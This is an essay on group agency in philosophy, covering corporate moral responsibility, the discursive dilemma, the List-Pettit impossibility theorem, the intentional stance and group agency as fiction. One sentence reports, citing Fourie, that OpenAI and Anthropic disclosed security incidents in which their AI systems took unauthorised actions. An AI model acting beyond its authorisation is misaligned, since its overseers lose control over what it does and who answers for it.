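# Ascribing agency to groups without blurring morally important distinctions

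## The worry and the distinctions at stake

People often speak of organisations as though they had minds, as in "The company knew the valve was faulty", an ordinary sentence in a newspaper or a courtroom. Philosophers discuss such talk under the heading of group agency, the question of whether an organised group, such as a firm, a university or a state, can itself believe, want and act, over and above what its members believe, want and do. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) recounts that after the Second World War several commentators held the German people collectively responsible for the atrocities, and that the philosopher H. D. Lewis replied that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Business corporations later became the standard example. Peter French argued in 1979 that they are moral persons, while Manuel Velasquez argued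 in 1983 that they are not responsible for anything they do. More recently, the same questions have come up about AI systems.

The sentence about the valve can commit a speaker to different claims. Suppose an engineer tested the valve and filed a report that a purchasing manager never opened, and the board approved the next shipment. Someone who says that the company knew may mean only that one employee did. She may mean that the firm's own procedures should have brought the report to the board, so the board's ignorance is no excuse. She may be a lawyer relying on a rule that counts an employee's knowledge as the employer's. Or she may mean literally that the company itself has views about its valves. Talk of corporate blame is just as ambiguous. Axeman, in a dissertation on French's theory, asks whether people who judge a corporation consider it a moral person, want it to accept a legal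 or compensatory burden, or really have its human decision-makers in mind.

Even someone who means it literally when they call a company an agent is making a claim only about agency. That claim doesn't settle whether the company deserves blame, whether anyone owes it anything, or whether it can sue.

### Four standings

An *intentional agent* (or agent) is something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the basis of both. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. The definition does not require language, consciousness or conscience, and List applies it to animals and robots as well as people. A *group agent* is an organised group that meets these conditions itself, over and above the agency of its members. To do this, it needs some procedure for forming a view.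 The pedestrians on a street have no such procedure, so they are an unstructured group, even though each of them is an agent.

A *moral agent* can also grasp moral reasons and act on them, and is therefore open to blame. List describes this extra capacity as the ability to judge what is right or permissible and to respond appropriately to that judgement. A fox in a henhouse has a goal and knows roughly where the hens are, but it doesn't understand that they belong to someone, and nobody thinks it has done wrong.

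A *moral patient*, or something with moral status, is something to which others can owe obligations for its own sake. Lovett and Riedener (2021) point out in *Group agents and moral status* that a person can have obligations concerning a hat, for example because she promised to return it, without owing anything to the hat.

A *legal person* is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights or duties. Fourie separates this status from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by one's own acts. A newborn, for example, can hold legal rights but cannot sign a contract. Corporations in the United States have long been settled legal persons, and this did not require discovering that they have an inner life. Sepinwall (2015), in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, calls their legal personhood a matter of convention and dates it to the 1886 Supreme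 Court case *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*.

Five examples show how far the standings come apart.

| | Intentional agent | Moral agent | Moral patient | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | No | Yes, on most views | Usually no; contested |
| Infant | Contested at birth, yes in a simple form later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Contested | Contested | Contested | Yes |
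| Chess program | Contested | No | No | No |

Some of these entries need defending. The law has conventionally denied animals legal agency because they cannot bear duties or pursue a claim, but Fourie notes that the formal concept of legal personhood does not exclude them and that some jurisdictions give them qualified standing. List counts chess-playing computers as AI systems but allows that the more limited systems may be better viewed as tools.

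Most of the disagreement concerns the company's row. Fourie reports Velasquez as holding that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. On this view, beliefs and purposes literally reside in conscious minds, and a group has them only "as if". List holds that some groups really are agents and that well-organised ones can be moral agents, but denies that they matter for their own sake. Lovett and Riedener describe the moral status of organisations as "fragmented" at first sight, meaning that people can owe them some things but not everything that people can owe one another.

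If List is right, a company is nearly the opposite of an infant. An infant has claims on everyone around it but cannot be blamed for anything, while a company can be blamed but has no claims of its own except those that serve somebody else. People have had less practice thinking morally about things like that than about infants, which may be one reason a word like "agent" makes them uneasy when it is applied to a company.

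### The worry as an argument

The unease is easier to assess in steps.

1. To call something an agent is to put it in the class of persons, or leads people to treat it as one.
2. Persons are open to blame, so blame moves to the supposed agent from the humans behind it.
3. Persons have claims on others, so the supposed agent gains claims.
4. In many cases both results are morally wrong.
5. So nobody should ascribe agency where the ascription gains nothing.

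The valve case, seen from the purchasing manager's side, illustrates step 2. Once everyone agrees that the company knew, they may overlook the person who left the report unopened. Some examples of step 3 are deliberately absurd. Lovett and Riedener imagine an electoral commissioner who receives a complaint from the bank Goldman Sachs that women and racial minorities can vote but organisations still cannot. Sepinwall mentions a real publicity stunt in which a woman announced that she was looking for a corporate spouse, reasoning that if corporations were persons for the purposes of political rights, they should be able to marry. Velasquez feared that an inflated idea of the corporation would lead people to sacrifice their own interests to its interests, and he foresaw a kind of corporate totalitarianism.

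The word "person" has two meanings in this argument. In step 2 it has to mean a moral agent, since only moral agents can be blamed, and in step 3 it has to mean a moral patient. The infant shows that these are different, so anyone who defends the argument needs step 1 to hold in both senses, and support for it in one sense may not support it in the other.

Step 1 also has two readings. On the conceptual reading, being an agent entails the other standings, so anyone who grants that the company believes and wants things has already granted, perhaps without noticing, that it is open to blame and has claims. French came close to holding this. The lecture slides *Corporate Moral Agency* quote his thesis that corporations should count as "full-fledged moral persons", with the privileges, rights and duties that normally go with that status. According to the Japanese study *経済活動と倫理* ("Economic Activity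 and Ethics"), French set two conditions for holding something to account: the event must come from its action, and the action must have been intentional. If nothing more is required, any intentional agent is answerable for what it does.

The dog shows that agency does not entail being open to blame, because it acts on beliefs and goals but is not a moral agent. It cannot show that agency does not entail having claims, because it is also a moral patient. A counterexample for claims would have to be an agent to which nobody can owe anything, and the candidates in the table, the company and the chess program, both have contested entries. A critic of the entailment can instead offer a theory of where claims come from. List proposes that nothing matters for its own sake unless it has, or could have, conscious experience. He treats agency as a matter of how a system functions, which an outside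 observer can study without settling whether the system feels anything. On that theory, agency alone confers no claims. List concedes that if moral status rested on the capacities of agents instead, a group or machine with the same capacities as a human being would deserve the same status.

Sepinwall defends a tighter connection, between moral agency and rights. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson had hoped to blame corporations while denying them many of the rights of persons, so he called them moral agents but not moral persons. Sepinwall argues that the theories of rights rule out this position. On a will theory, to have a right is to have a choice about whether to enforce someone else's duty, and any moral agent can make such choices. On an interest theory, rights protect interests, and one can say that a company has no interests of its own because it is not conscious. Sepinwall replies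 that the company then cannot be a moral agent either, since moral agency requires consciousness. List would reject that last premise. The objection also applies only to someone who ascribes moral agency to companies, and not just agency. It gives no reason to think that someone who says only "the company believed the valve was safe" has conceded any rights.

On the psychological reading, step 1 is the claim that people who hear that a company knows, wants and decides will tend to treat it as a person, whatever the speaker meant. The dog example does not answer this worry, because people can draw an inference that does not follow. A careful definition of "agent" at the top of a philosophy paper does not answer it either, if the word then reaches readers who never saw the definition. Velasquez's fear of corporate totalitarianism is a worry of this kind. He thought that corporations are not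 moral agents at all and, on Sepinwall's account, offered the fear as a prudential reason in addition to his conceptual ones. Experiments are needed to test whether listeners make the inference and whether it extends to blame or claims.

AI raises the psychological version of the worry again. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University distinguishes flesh-and-blood, institutional and synthetic moral agency in the title of a talk on avoiding "misplaced responsibility", listed on the programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). Fourie observes that when OpenAI and Anthropic reported security incidents, nobody ascribed their systems' unauthorised actions to the company or to the developers who had set up the tests. Step 2 predicts this outcome, though Fourie does not claim that talk of agents caused it. Responsibility can also go unassigned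 for more ordinary reasons, such as a long chain of contributors.

### What refusing the ascription can cost

Caution about ascribing agency to groups can also blur morally important distinctions. Suppose two valve makers each sell a faulty valve. At the first, an inspector forges a test record, against the firm's rules and despite its checks. At the second, all staff follow a standing instruction to ship any valve that narrowly fails its test. An employee ships the valve in both cases, so if we can describe only what individual people do, the cases begin to look alike, and we may be tempted to respond to both by dismissing an inspector. At the second firm that would change nothing, because the next inspector would receive the same instruction.

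List makes a related point using the 1987 sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company's safety procedures were terrible at every level, but after long legal proceedings, no one bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call this shortfall a *responsibility gap*, where blame seems due but no individual deserves enough of it. List takes the case as evidence that the law can miss a systemic failure when we focus only on individuals.

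A gap in human responsibility is not yet evidence that the company was a fit target for blame, and List himself warns against inferring a responsible agent from such a gap. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which few humans are responsible, but no one concludes that the hurricane is responsible. Sepinwall similarly says that wishing a company were a moral agent does not make it one.

We can also distinguish the two valve makers without treating either as a full moral agent. Sepinwall describes a proposal by the philosopher Larry May, on which a corporation is at fault for an employee's wrong if other employees failed in their duty to set up mechanisms that would have prevented it. May ascribes the wrong to the company but denies that the company is a full moral agent or a full moral person. A stricter individualist could speak only of the managers who wrote the shipping instruction and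 the staff who obeyed it. That description mentions the policy, but it is hard to say whether it leaves anything out, such as the fact that the instruction would have stayed in force even if everyone who wrote it had left.

### Two tests

Step 5 of the argument rules out ascribing agency to groups only when doing so gains nothing, so even someone who firmly believes in group agents could accept it as it stands. How much it rules out depends on what counts as a gain, which raises two questions that need separate answers.

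Under the *explanatory test*, we should ascribe agency only if doing so explains or predicts behaviour clearly better than a description without it. A thermostat that "wants" the room warmer is a standard candidate for failing the test. The valve maker with the standing instruction might pass, if an outsider can predict its shipments better by knowing the firm's aims than by knowing who is on duty. For realists such as List, passing the test is evidence of agency but does not constitute it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to.

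An ascription passes the *practical test* if it changes what anyone should do, such as whom to blame, make pay, reform or protect. It can pass without giving the group any moral status. If thinking of the second valve maker as an agent with a policy leads a regulator to have the instruction withdrawn, that is a practical gain for the people near the valves.

The result of one test does not settle the result of the other. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) similarly separates the underlying questions. It argues that social scientists should decide whether organisations are entities distinct from their members by asking which theory explains most, but that only individual humans can have rights and duties, even if the best theory treats organisations as persons. Thinking that a chess program wants to trap her queen may help a player predict its moves, but it does not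 create anyone new to blame, compensate or protect. Conversely, Velasquez, in Fourie's account, allows for a prescriptive kind of "as if", common in law, in which somebody declares that an entity is to be treated as though it had intentions. Such a declaration can decide who pays for the valve, but it need not explain why the firm shipped it.

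## How an organised group can hold a view of its own

A valve maker's aims can explain what it ships only if the firm can have aims, and most collections of people cannot. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) sorts groups by how much connects their members. People with even telephone numbers have almost nothing in common. A shared language affects how its speakers behave towards one another, but they do not act together. Museums, juries and states act for a shared purpose, and Pettit looks for group agents only among such purposive groups.

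A group needs more than a shared purpose to hold a view of its own. Friends who arrange a dinner intend to eat together, but Lewis-Martin (2022) points out in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* that what such a group does depends on its members' attitudes. If they all lose interest, the group no longer intends to have dinner. A large company, by contrast, can keep pursuing an aim that most of its staff don't share. Lewis-Martin observes that a strike by most of the staff would make no sense if their aims and the company's were the same. He also notes that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died.

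### From decision structures to conditions for agency

Peter French explained this difference by what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. It consists of an organisation chart, which sets out the firm's posts and their levels of authority, and rules for recognising when a decision by the people in those posts counts as the corporation's own. If the directors of the valve maker vote at a proper meeting, and in line with company policy, to ship a batch, that is the company's decision under the rules. If they agree over lunch that the batch should go out, they are only expressing their own opinion. A crowd has no chart or rules, so nothing its members do could count as the crowd's decision in this way.

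Critics replied that official charts often fail to describe how firms actually decide. If the board approves whatever the purchasing manager proposes, French's rules count that approval as the company's decision, even though it explains little of what the company does. Structure is also a matter of degree, since even a mob may have ringleaders. And we can use the rules to identify the company's decisions, but not to judge whether those decisions fit together well enough to belong to a single agent.

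List and Philip Pettit address this last problem. According to *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023), their 2011 book requires a group to meet the same conditions as any other intentional agent. It must represent its surroundings, have goals and be able to act on the two together. It must also be minimally rational, because representations and goals that contradict one another cannot guide action. If a committee's minutes record that a safety device works and also that it doesn't, no one can tell from the minutes what the committee will do.

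A group that votes on each question and adopts the majority view can fail to meet the rationality condition, even when every voter is consistent.

### The safety committee

Three people, A, B and C, sit on a factory's safety committee. They have to judge whether a danger is serious (p), whether a protective device works (r) and whether to install it (q). They all accept that the factory should install the device if and only if the danger is serious and the device works.

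| | p: the danger is serious | r: the device works | q: install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member follows the rule, but the majority positions together break it. The committee would say that the danger is serious and the device works, but refuse to install it. This happens because a different majority supports each premise. A and B accept p, A and C accept r, and only A accepts both.

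Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the example of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. Their votes follow the same pattern as the committee's. Pettit calls the general version the *discursive dilemma* because the problem can affect any group that reasons from shared premises.

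The committee can restore consistency by using a *premise-based procedure*. It votes on p and r, accepts both, and therefore accepts q, so the factory installs the device. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, the committee votes directly on q and rejects it. It then cannot accept both premises, so it needs a further rule to decide which to give up. It could say that the danger is serious but the device doesn't work, that the device works but the danger isn't serious, or that neither is true. The explanation would matter to a worker who asks why the machine has no guard, because the first is a reason to look for a better device, while the second suggests that there is no need for one.

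So a committee can end up with different views even when the same people cast the same votes, and someone who knows only what the members think cannot predict which views it will hold.

In this example the premise-based result happens to match A's opinions, but Pettit describes a workplace where the result matches nobody's. The employees own the company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet every premise passes by two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure would commit the company to making it.

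Most groups do not vote on premises and conclusions at one sitting, but they can face the same problem over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If it is unwilling to borrow, its earlier promises may require cuts that most members now oppose. Another majority vote could leave the party with inconsistent policies.

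### The impossibility result

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer, but List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of the following conditions at once:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which members hold which views, only how many do.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and the same pattern of judgements gives the same result for every proposition.
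- *Collective rationality*: the group accepts each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The result holds for any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction.

The committee's votes prove the result for three people. Here q means "p and r". Two members accept p, two accept r and two accept "not q". Anonymity makes it irrelevant which two they are, so systematicity requires the committee to accept all three propositions or reject all three, and it contradicts itself either way. If it accepts them, it holds that the danger is serious and that the device works, but denies that both are true. If it rejects them, it must accept "not p", "not r" and q, so it denies each claim while holding that both are true.

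The proof is shorter for a group with an even number of members. When the members divide equally over p, the same number accept p as accept "not p", so the group must accept both or neither. In a group of five, the committee's problem arises again if two people accept both premises, one accepts only p, one accepts only r and one accepts neither. Larger odd-numbered groups have similar cases. The reasoning does not depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds support, for example, would not help.

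A group can still reach rational views if it gives up one of the conditions. A dictatorship gives up anonymity by adopting one member's judgements on everything. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since members' votes on q no longer decide the group's view on q. Requiring unanimity would leave the committee in the example with no view on p, r or q. Pettit sets this option aside because it would leave groups unable to agree on many pressing questions.

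The remaining option is to rule out some combinations of members' views, which is less artificial than it sounds. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the problem disappears when opinions are suitably aligned, meaning that the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all who reject it on the other. A, B and C cannot do this because each is alone on one of the three questions and so would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. If C had rejected r as well as p, the order A, B, C would have worked, and the majority would have said consistently that the danger is serious, the device doesn't work and the factory shouldn't install it.

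### What the result shows about group minds

Pettit concludes that groups which impose reason on their collective judgements are subjects in their own right, although he denies that they are collectively conscious. According to Moen, List and Pettit attribute a reflective mind to a group when its members or procedures correct inconsistent majority judgements, and they credit such a group with a "surprising degree of autonomy".

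The theorem supports part of this. No one can work out what a rational group thinks just by applying one standard rule to the members' opinions on each proposition in turn. So a group's view is not always the majority's view.

A group can hold a view of its own without that view being independent of its members. Under the premise-based procedure, the members' votes on p and r, together with the rule, completely determine the committee's position on q. Moen argues that when members reach a consistent position through discussion, the reasoning takes place in their own minds, so we don't need to assume a group mind as well. He also thinks members can keep control by voting strategically, which is part of his case for treating group agency as a useful fiction.

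The theorem also cannot show that anything has a mind, because it concerns ways of combining yes-or-no judgements and would apply equally if A, B and C were three instruments wired to a control panel. A group can be an agent without facing the dilemma. A committee whose members' opinions always align can use majority voting without contradiction, and it may still have goals and act on what it takes to be true. The case for calling a group an agent depends on List and Pettit's conditions. The theorem helps explain why a group with diverse members and many connected decisions needs some structure to meet those conditions reliably.

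Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group could acquire that structure. On Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively. But if the group has to make this undertaking, it seemingly must already be an agent. One reply is that the founders can make it as individuals, just as friends can arrange a dinner without first becoming a single agent. In the encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* (2024), Shussett reports that List and Pettit even allow that a group agent can sometimes form without any joint intention to create it.

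### Giving and keeping its word

A committee may have an excellent voting rule and ignore it, so its written procedures do not prove that it is an agent. Pettit's later paper *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes two kinds of evidence: how a system interacts with its impersonal environment and how it interacts with other persons. Both may be relevant for a human being, but Pettit argues that in practice only dealings with other persons can establish that a group is an agent. The groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments.

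Pettit (2023) lists this ability among five elements of group agency. The group must pursue purposes flexibly, and its members must go along with this. It must also authorise a voice, construct one, and be capable of commitment. The voting problem also matters here, because a spokesperson cannot commit the safety committee to anything definite if the committee's positions contradict one another.

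Suppose the committee promises the night shift that the device will be in place by March, but the money runs short. If the committee finds more money or asks the shift to accept a later date, the workers have some reason to think that the committee itself has a position on the device. They have much less reason to think so if the committee does nothing and two members explain that they personally voted no.

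This is a plausible way to detect group agents, but too strict as a definition of agency. A dog has goals and acts on them without promising anything. A secretive organisation is a harder case. Shussett reports that List and Pettit treat a terrorist cell as a possible group agent, and such a cell could pursue a goal for years without giving its word to any outsider. Pettit does allow for indirect evidence, which might include threats or claims of responsibility. Keeping one's word also isn't the same as grasping moral reasons, so a group that passes this test may still not be a moral agent.

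### Four cases

Suppose a dozen strangers on a beach see a swimmer in difficulty and could reach her by forming a human chain. Each is an agent who may want to help. But the group has no view about whether the chain would hold, and no way of reaching a view, so it fails List and Pettit's conditions, even if the strangers have a duty to organise. If someone shouts instructions and they link arms, they are acting together. But the plan lasts only as long as they all stick to it, so they are still much more like the friends at dinner than like a company.

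Headlines about what the bond market "wants" can be useful, and bond prices respond to information about the world. But the traders have their own goals, and the buyer and seller of a bond may well expect opposite outcomes. A finance minister can borrow from investors or try to reassure them, but she cannot make a deal with the market itself, because nobody can speak for it. According to Moen, Pettit accepts that talk of the market as an agent is metaphorical.

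A dictator's state can meet the conditions fairly easily. Its officials gather information and carry out orders, and it avoids the voting problem because only one person's judgements count. Shussett reports that List and Pettit put dictatorship at one end of a range of ways a group can authorise people to act for it. Moen points out that the attitudes of such a group are simply the dictator's. These claims are compatible, since the state may be an organised agent even though its views add nothing to his. There is some reason to distinguish the state from the dictator, because his successors ordinarily inherit the treaties he signed and the debts he took on in its name.

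A corporation has the strongest claim of the four. It usually has a decision structure, keeps records, can outlast all its members and regularly makes contracts. But being a corporation in law does not guarantee any of this in practice. A shell company whose only director signs whatever the owner sends him resembles the dictatorship. A large firm might tell its customers that it tests every valve when its factory has stopped testing them. If no person or procedure in the firm would ever compare the claim with what the factory does, then even with a clear organisation chart, it is hard to say what the firm believes about its valves.

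### The charge of ascribing agency too freely

List and Pettit think that other philosophers recognise too many group agents. Moen cites their charge of "over-ascription of agency" and explains that, on their view, people do not form a group agent merely by acting together on intentions based on what they expect of one another. The charge threatens accounts such as Margaret Gilbert's, on which two people who commit themselves to a walk together form a "plural subject" that acts as one. If we know what each walker intends and expects of the other, a third agent seems to add nothing to our understanding of the walk. Gilbert uses joint commitment to explain why either walker may complain if the other suddenly leaves. Either may indeed complain, but this seems to be because the two people owe something to each other, which does not obviously require a further agent.

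Confusing a mere collective with a group agent could lead to the wrong remedy for an injustice. Lewis-Martin argues that when a mere collective causes an injustice, only the people involved are responsible, and preventing a repetition means educating them or changing their circumstances. When a group agent causes it, the better remedy is more likely to be restructuring the group or changing its incentives. Someone who mistook the crowd on the beach for a group agent would look for a structure to reform where none existed.

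The rival accounts are permissive in different ways. Frank Hindriks, who regards Pettit's account as the most restrictive in the literature, wants to explain ordinary collective agency and doubts that it requires a procedure for forming rational judgements. Lewis-Martin does not require beliefs or desires, and counts even bacteria as agents. For him, a group agent is a system whose processes produce and sustain one another, so that it runs down or fails if any of them stops. His standard is looser than List and Pettit's about what goes on inside an agent, but it still sharply separates organisations from people who simply do things together, such as reading groups, groups of friends and romantic couples, which he excludes.

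Carol Rovane thinks that List and Pettit require too little of a group agent. In Shussett's account, she holds that a true group agent must be able to deliberate from its own point of view and criticise itself, so that it makes sense to ask why it did what it did. A chairperson could produce consistent decisions for years by running the safety committee's votes through a premise-based rule, but on Rovane's view the committee would not be an agent unless it could also reconsider its reasons and answer for them.

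## When calling a group an agent explains something

People who deal with a safety committee may only want to know what it will do next, whether or not it can answer for its reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of agency around this kind of prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as rational. We work out what it wants and what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A competitor who takes this stance towards the valve maker doesn't need to know who writes the firm's bids. The competitor might reason that the firm wants a contract with a shipyard, knows that the shipyard is short of money, and will therefore offer a low price.

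For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent. List quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. Dennett also proposed a rule of parsimony, which Moen takes from a 1976 paper. Under this rule, we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. Dennett was not writing about groups in particular, but Moen applies the rule to them and says List and Pettit accept it too.

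List worries that Dennett's definition makes agency depend on the observer, so he treats explanatory success only as evidence of agency. He also says we should not ascribe free will to a system unless viewing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. On his account, free will requires agency, a choice between alternatives and control over the resulting action. The explanatory test applies the same standard of clear superiority to agency.

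### The thermostat and the chess program

A thermostat set to 20 degrees closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below 20, and that description predicts everything it does. We could also say that the thermostat believes the room is at 17 degrees, wants it to be at 20, and so chooses to turn on the heating, but this is more complicated and can mislead us. A person who wanted a warm room and found the heating broken might shut the window or light a fire, but the thermostat will just keep its switch closed.

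A chess program looks more like an agent, because it scores the legal moves and plays the best one. But List points out that its scoring leads from each position to exactly one move, so we can describe the program without mentioning choices, as a rule that turns each position into the next. He concludes that ascribing free will to the program would be over-interpreting it.

This example is less clear than the thermostat. List allows in a footnote that if we need the program's scoring function to state the rule, we may not have got rid of the goal. An opponent at the board can't calculate the rule, and will do better by asking what the program is trying to achieve. List also accepts that ascribing agency can be warranted when a system is too complex for other explanations to be practical. So the program may fail the test for its programmer and pass it for its opponent. If passing the test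 made something an agent, the program would then be an agent for the opponent but not for the programmer, whereas if passing is only evidence of agency, the two have different evidence about the same program.

### What makes the difference to a company's decision

List's account of causal control gives us a more exact way to compare explanations. When he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, we explain this by his intention to vote yes, and not by the precise state of his brain. On List's account, a mental state is the *difference-making cause* of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

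1. Without that mental state, the action would not have taken place.
2. The same mental state would still have led to the action if the circumstances had been slightly different.

The precise state of his brain is too fine-grained to play this role, since he would presumably have raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently.

List states these conditions for persons, but we can apply them to the valve maker whose staff follow a standing instruction to ship any valve that narrowly fails its test. Suppose an inspector called Kim passes one of these valves. Without the policy, the valve would have stayed in the factory. With the policy, a similar valve would still have shipped on another day under another inspector. So the firm's policy satisfies both conditions. Kim's decision fits them less well, because if Kim had refused, a supervisor would have asked someone else.

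At the other valve maker, an inspector forged a test record, and that decision explains why the valve was shipped. If the inspector had recorded the result honestly, the valve would have stayed in the factory. The firm's policy cannot explain the shipment, because the policy was not to ship such valves.

An individualist can accept all this and still deny that the first firm is an agent. The policy made the difference, but "the policy" may just be a short name for the fact that managers wrote an instruction and that enough of the staff would obey it. This fact about people also satisfies both conditions, and it is not too fine-grained, as a description of someone's neurons would be. A difference-making cause also doesn't have to be an agent's belief or aim, since a timetable can make the difference to when a train leaves.

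We would have better evidence of agency if the firm adjusted its policy to serve a goal. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit contrasts a sunflower, which reliably turns to follow the sun, with a simple robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and stands them up. The robot has to register each bottle's size, shape and position and adjust its movements accordingly. The sunflower responds to too little variation to count as an agent.

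Pettit makes the same point about rescuers who form a human chain on a beach. We might ask what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and found a child on a crumbling cliff. The way the group is organised doesn't tell us, so we could only guess what plan such helpful people would think of. A company, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, so there is often a fact about how it would respond to a new situation, even if some of its staff had changed.

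The valve maker could resemble either the robot or the sunflower. Suppose customers return so many faulty valves that stricter testing would be cheaper. If the firm then withdraws its instruction for the models returned most often, someone who knows that it aims to keep costs down could have predicted this without knowing who made the decision. But if the instruction stays in force whatever it costs, because nobody has the job of reviewing it, the firm's aims don't help explain the shipments, and we would do better to say that the staff are following an old rule.

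### Members who vote strategically

Moen thinks even well-organised groups are not real agents. He starts with the individual members and asks how much of the group's behaviour he can explain without mentioning a group agent. List and Pettit had argued that a group controls its own views, because these can differ from its members' views. Moen replies that the members know how the group makes decisions and can act on that knowledge.

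One way to do this is to control the agenda. On the safety committee, B thinks that the danger is serious but the device doesn't work, so B opposes installing it. If B sets the agenda and calls a vote only on installing the device, the committee rejects it two to one. If B instead calls votes on the two premises and lets the conclusion follow, the committee installs it. Moen suggests that we can explain the first result by supposing that B cared most about the device, and the second by supposing that B cared most about getting the committee to recognise the danger.

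Members who don't control the agenda can still vote against their own opinions. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee installs the device if everyone votes honestly. Suppose B wants above all to prevent the installation, and so votes "no" on the danger despite believing it is serious.

| | p: the danger is serious | r: the device works |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | No (but believes yes) | No |
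| C | No | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes |

The committee now rejects p, so it doesn't install the device. C could have achieved the same result by falsely voting "no" on r.

Such opportunities are common. Moen cites a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that any procedure with three or more possible outcomes is open to manipulation unless it is a dictatorship. Franz Dietrich and List proved a similar result for groups that judge connected propositions.

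How members use these opportunities depends on what they care about. If B and C care most about the outcome, they can block the device by lying about a premise under the premise-based procedure, or by voting honestly under the conclusion-based one. But suppose B cares most about the committee accepting that the danger is serious, and C about it accepting that the device works. They can then vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, but under the conclusion-based procedure they have a reason to vote for the device even though they oppose it, because deciding to install it commits the committee to both premises.

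| | B and C each care most about a premise they accept | B and C care most about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Installs the device | Does not install it |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Installs the device | Does not install it |

The choice of procedure decides whether the factory gets the device if everyone votes honestly, but makes no difference if B and C vote strategically. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the result, and that we miss this if we think of the procedure as a group mind. He uses the same point against List and Pettit's argument that we can't understand a group by looking only at its members, just as we can't understand a person by looking only at neurons. He objects that neurons, unlike group members, don't work out what the brain is about to decide and change their behaviour to prevent it.

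In another of Moen's cases, we can't make sense of a group by taking the intentional stance. To adapt the case to the safety committee, suppose that all three members can see that the danger is serious, but B and C don't want the device. Neither knows how the others will vote on whether it works, so to be safe each votes "no" on the danger. The committee then officially denies that the danger is serious, though all its members believe it is. We can usually make sense of a false belief by finding, for example, that the truth was hard to discover, but here the members knew the truth and kept it out of the committee's decision. Dennett advises looking at a system's physical parts when it seems to be malfunctioning, and for Moen the parts of a group are its members.

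The case shows that describing a group as an agent can hide important facts about its members. An injured worker who reads the committee's minutes might wrongly think that nobody had noticed the danger. Moen also shows that a group's views can differ from its members' honest opinions without the group being in control of those views.

It doesn't follow that members generally control their groups. The theorems show that someone will sometimes be able to gain by voting dishonestly, but that person must also guess the other votes correctly and have a vote that can change the result. B's false vote can change the committee's view of the danger only because A thinks the danger is serious and C doesn't. In a large firm, where each decision depends on many others, few employees are likely to have this much influence.

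Agenda-setting explanations are also a little too easy to find. Moen says we can understand the outcome as the agenda setter's construction "whichever way it goes". But if we infer what B cared about only from how the vote turned out, we haven't explained the vote. We need independent evidence, such as what B told a colleague beforehand. Parsimony should make us reluctant to assume hidden motives as well as group minds.

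Moen and List also seem to apply different tests. Moen counts a group as a real agent only if we can't explain its behaviour without ascribing beliefs and desires to it, while List requires only that the explanation in terms of agency be clearly better. Companies do nothing without people, so some explanation in terms of individuals will nearly always exist, and few groups could pass Moen's test. List's test gives different answers for different groups. The members' motives best explain why a committee of three denied an obvious danger. But when a valve maker with thousands of employees kept adjusting its prices in the same way under three chief executives, the firm's aims may be the better explanation.

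### Three kinds of fiction

Moen thinks people can keep talking about groups as agents, provided they recognise that this is a useful fiction. He distinguishes three such fictions, following Pettit (2014), who described them in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* in order to reject them.

On the first view, group agency is an *expressive fiction*, a metaphor or shorthand for what the members think and do. Moen cites the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members.

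On the second view, group agency is a *pragmatic fiction*. The agency belongs to the group's representative or representatives, and we credit the group with it to give the representatives' decisions more weight or legitimacy. Thomas Hobbes held that a group can speak only through a spokesperson. If an assembly speaks for the group, he counts its majority's voice as the voice of all.

A *theoretical fiction* is a device for explaining or predicting behaviour. For example, scholars of international relations may say that one country will cut its defence spending if it "believes" that another will do the same. They usually don't think countries literally have beliefs.

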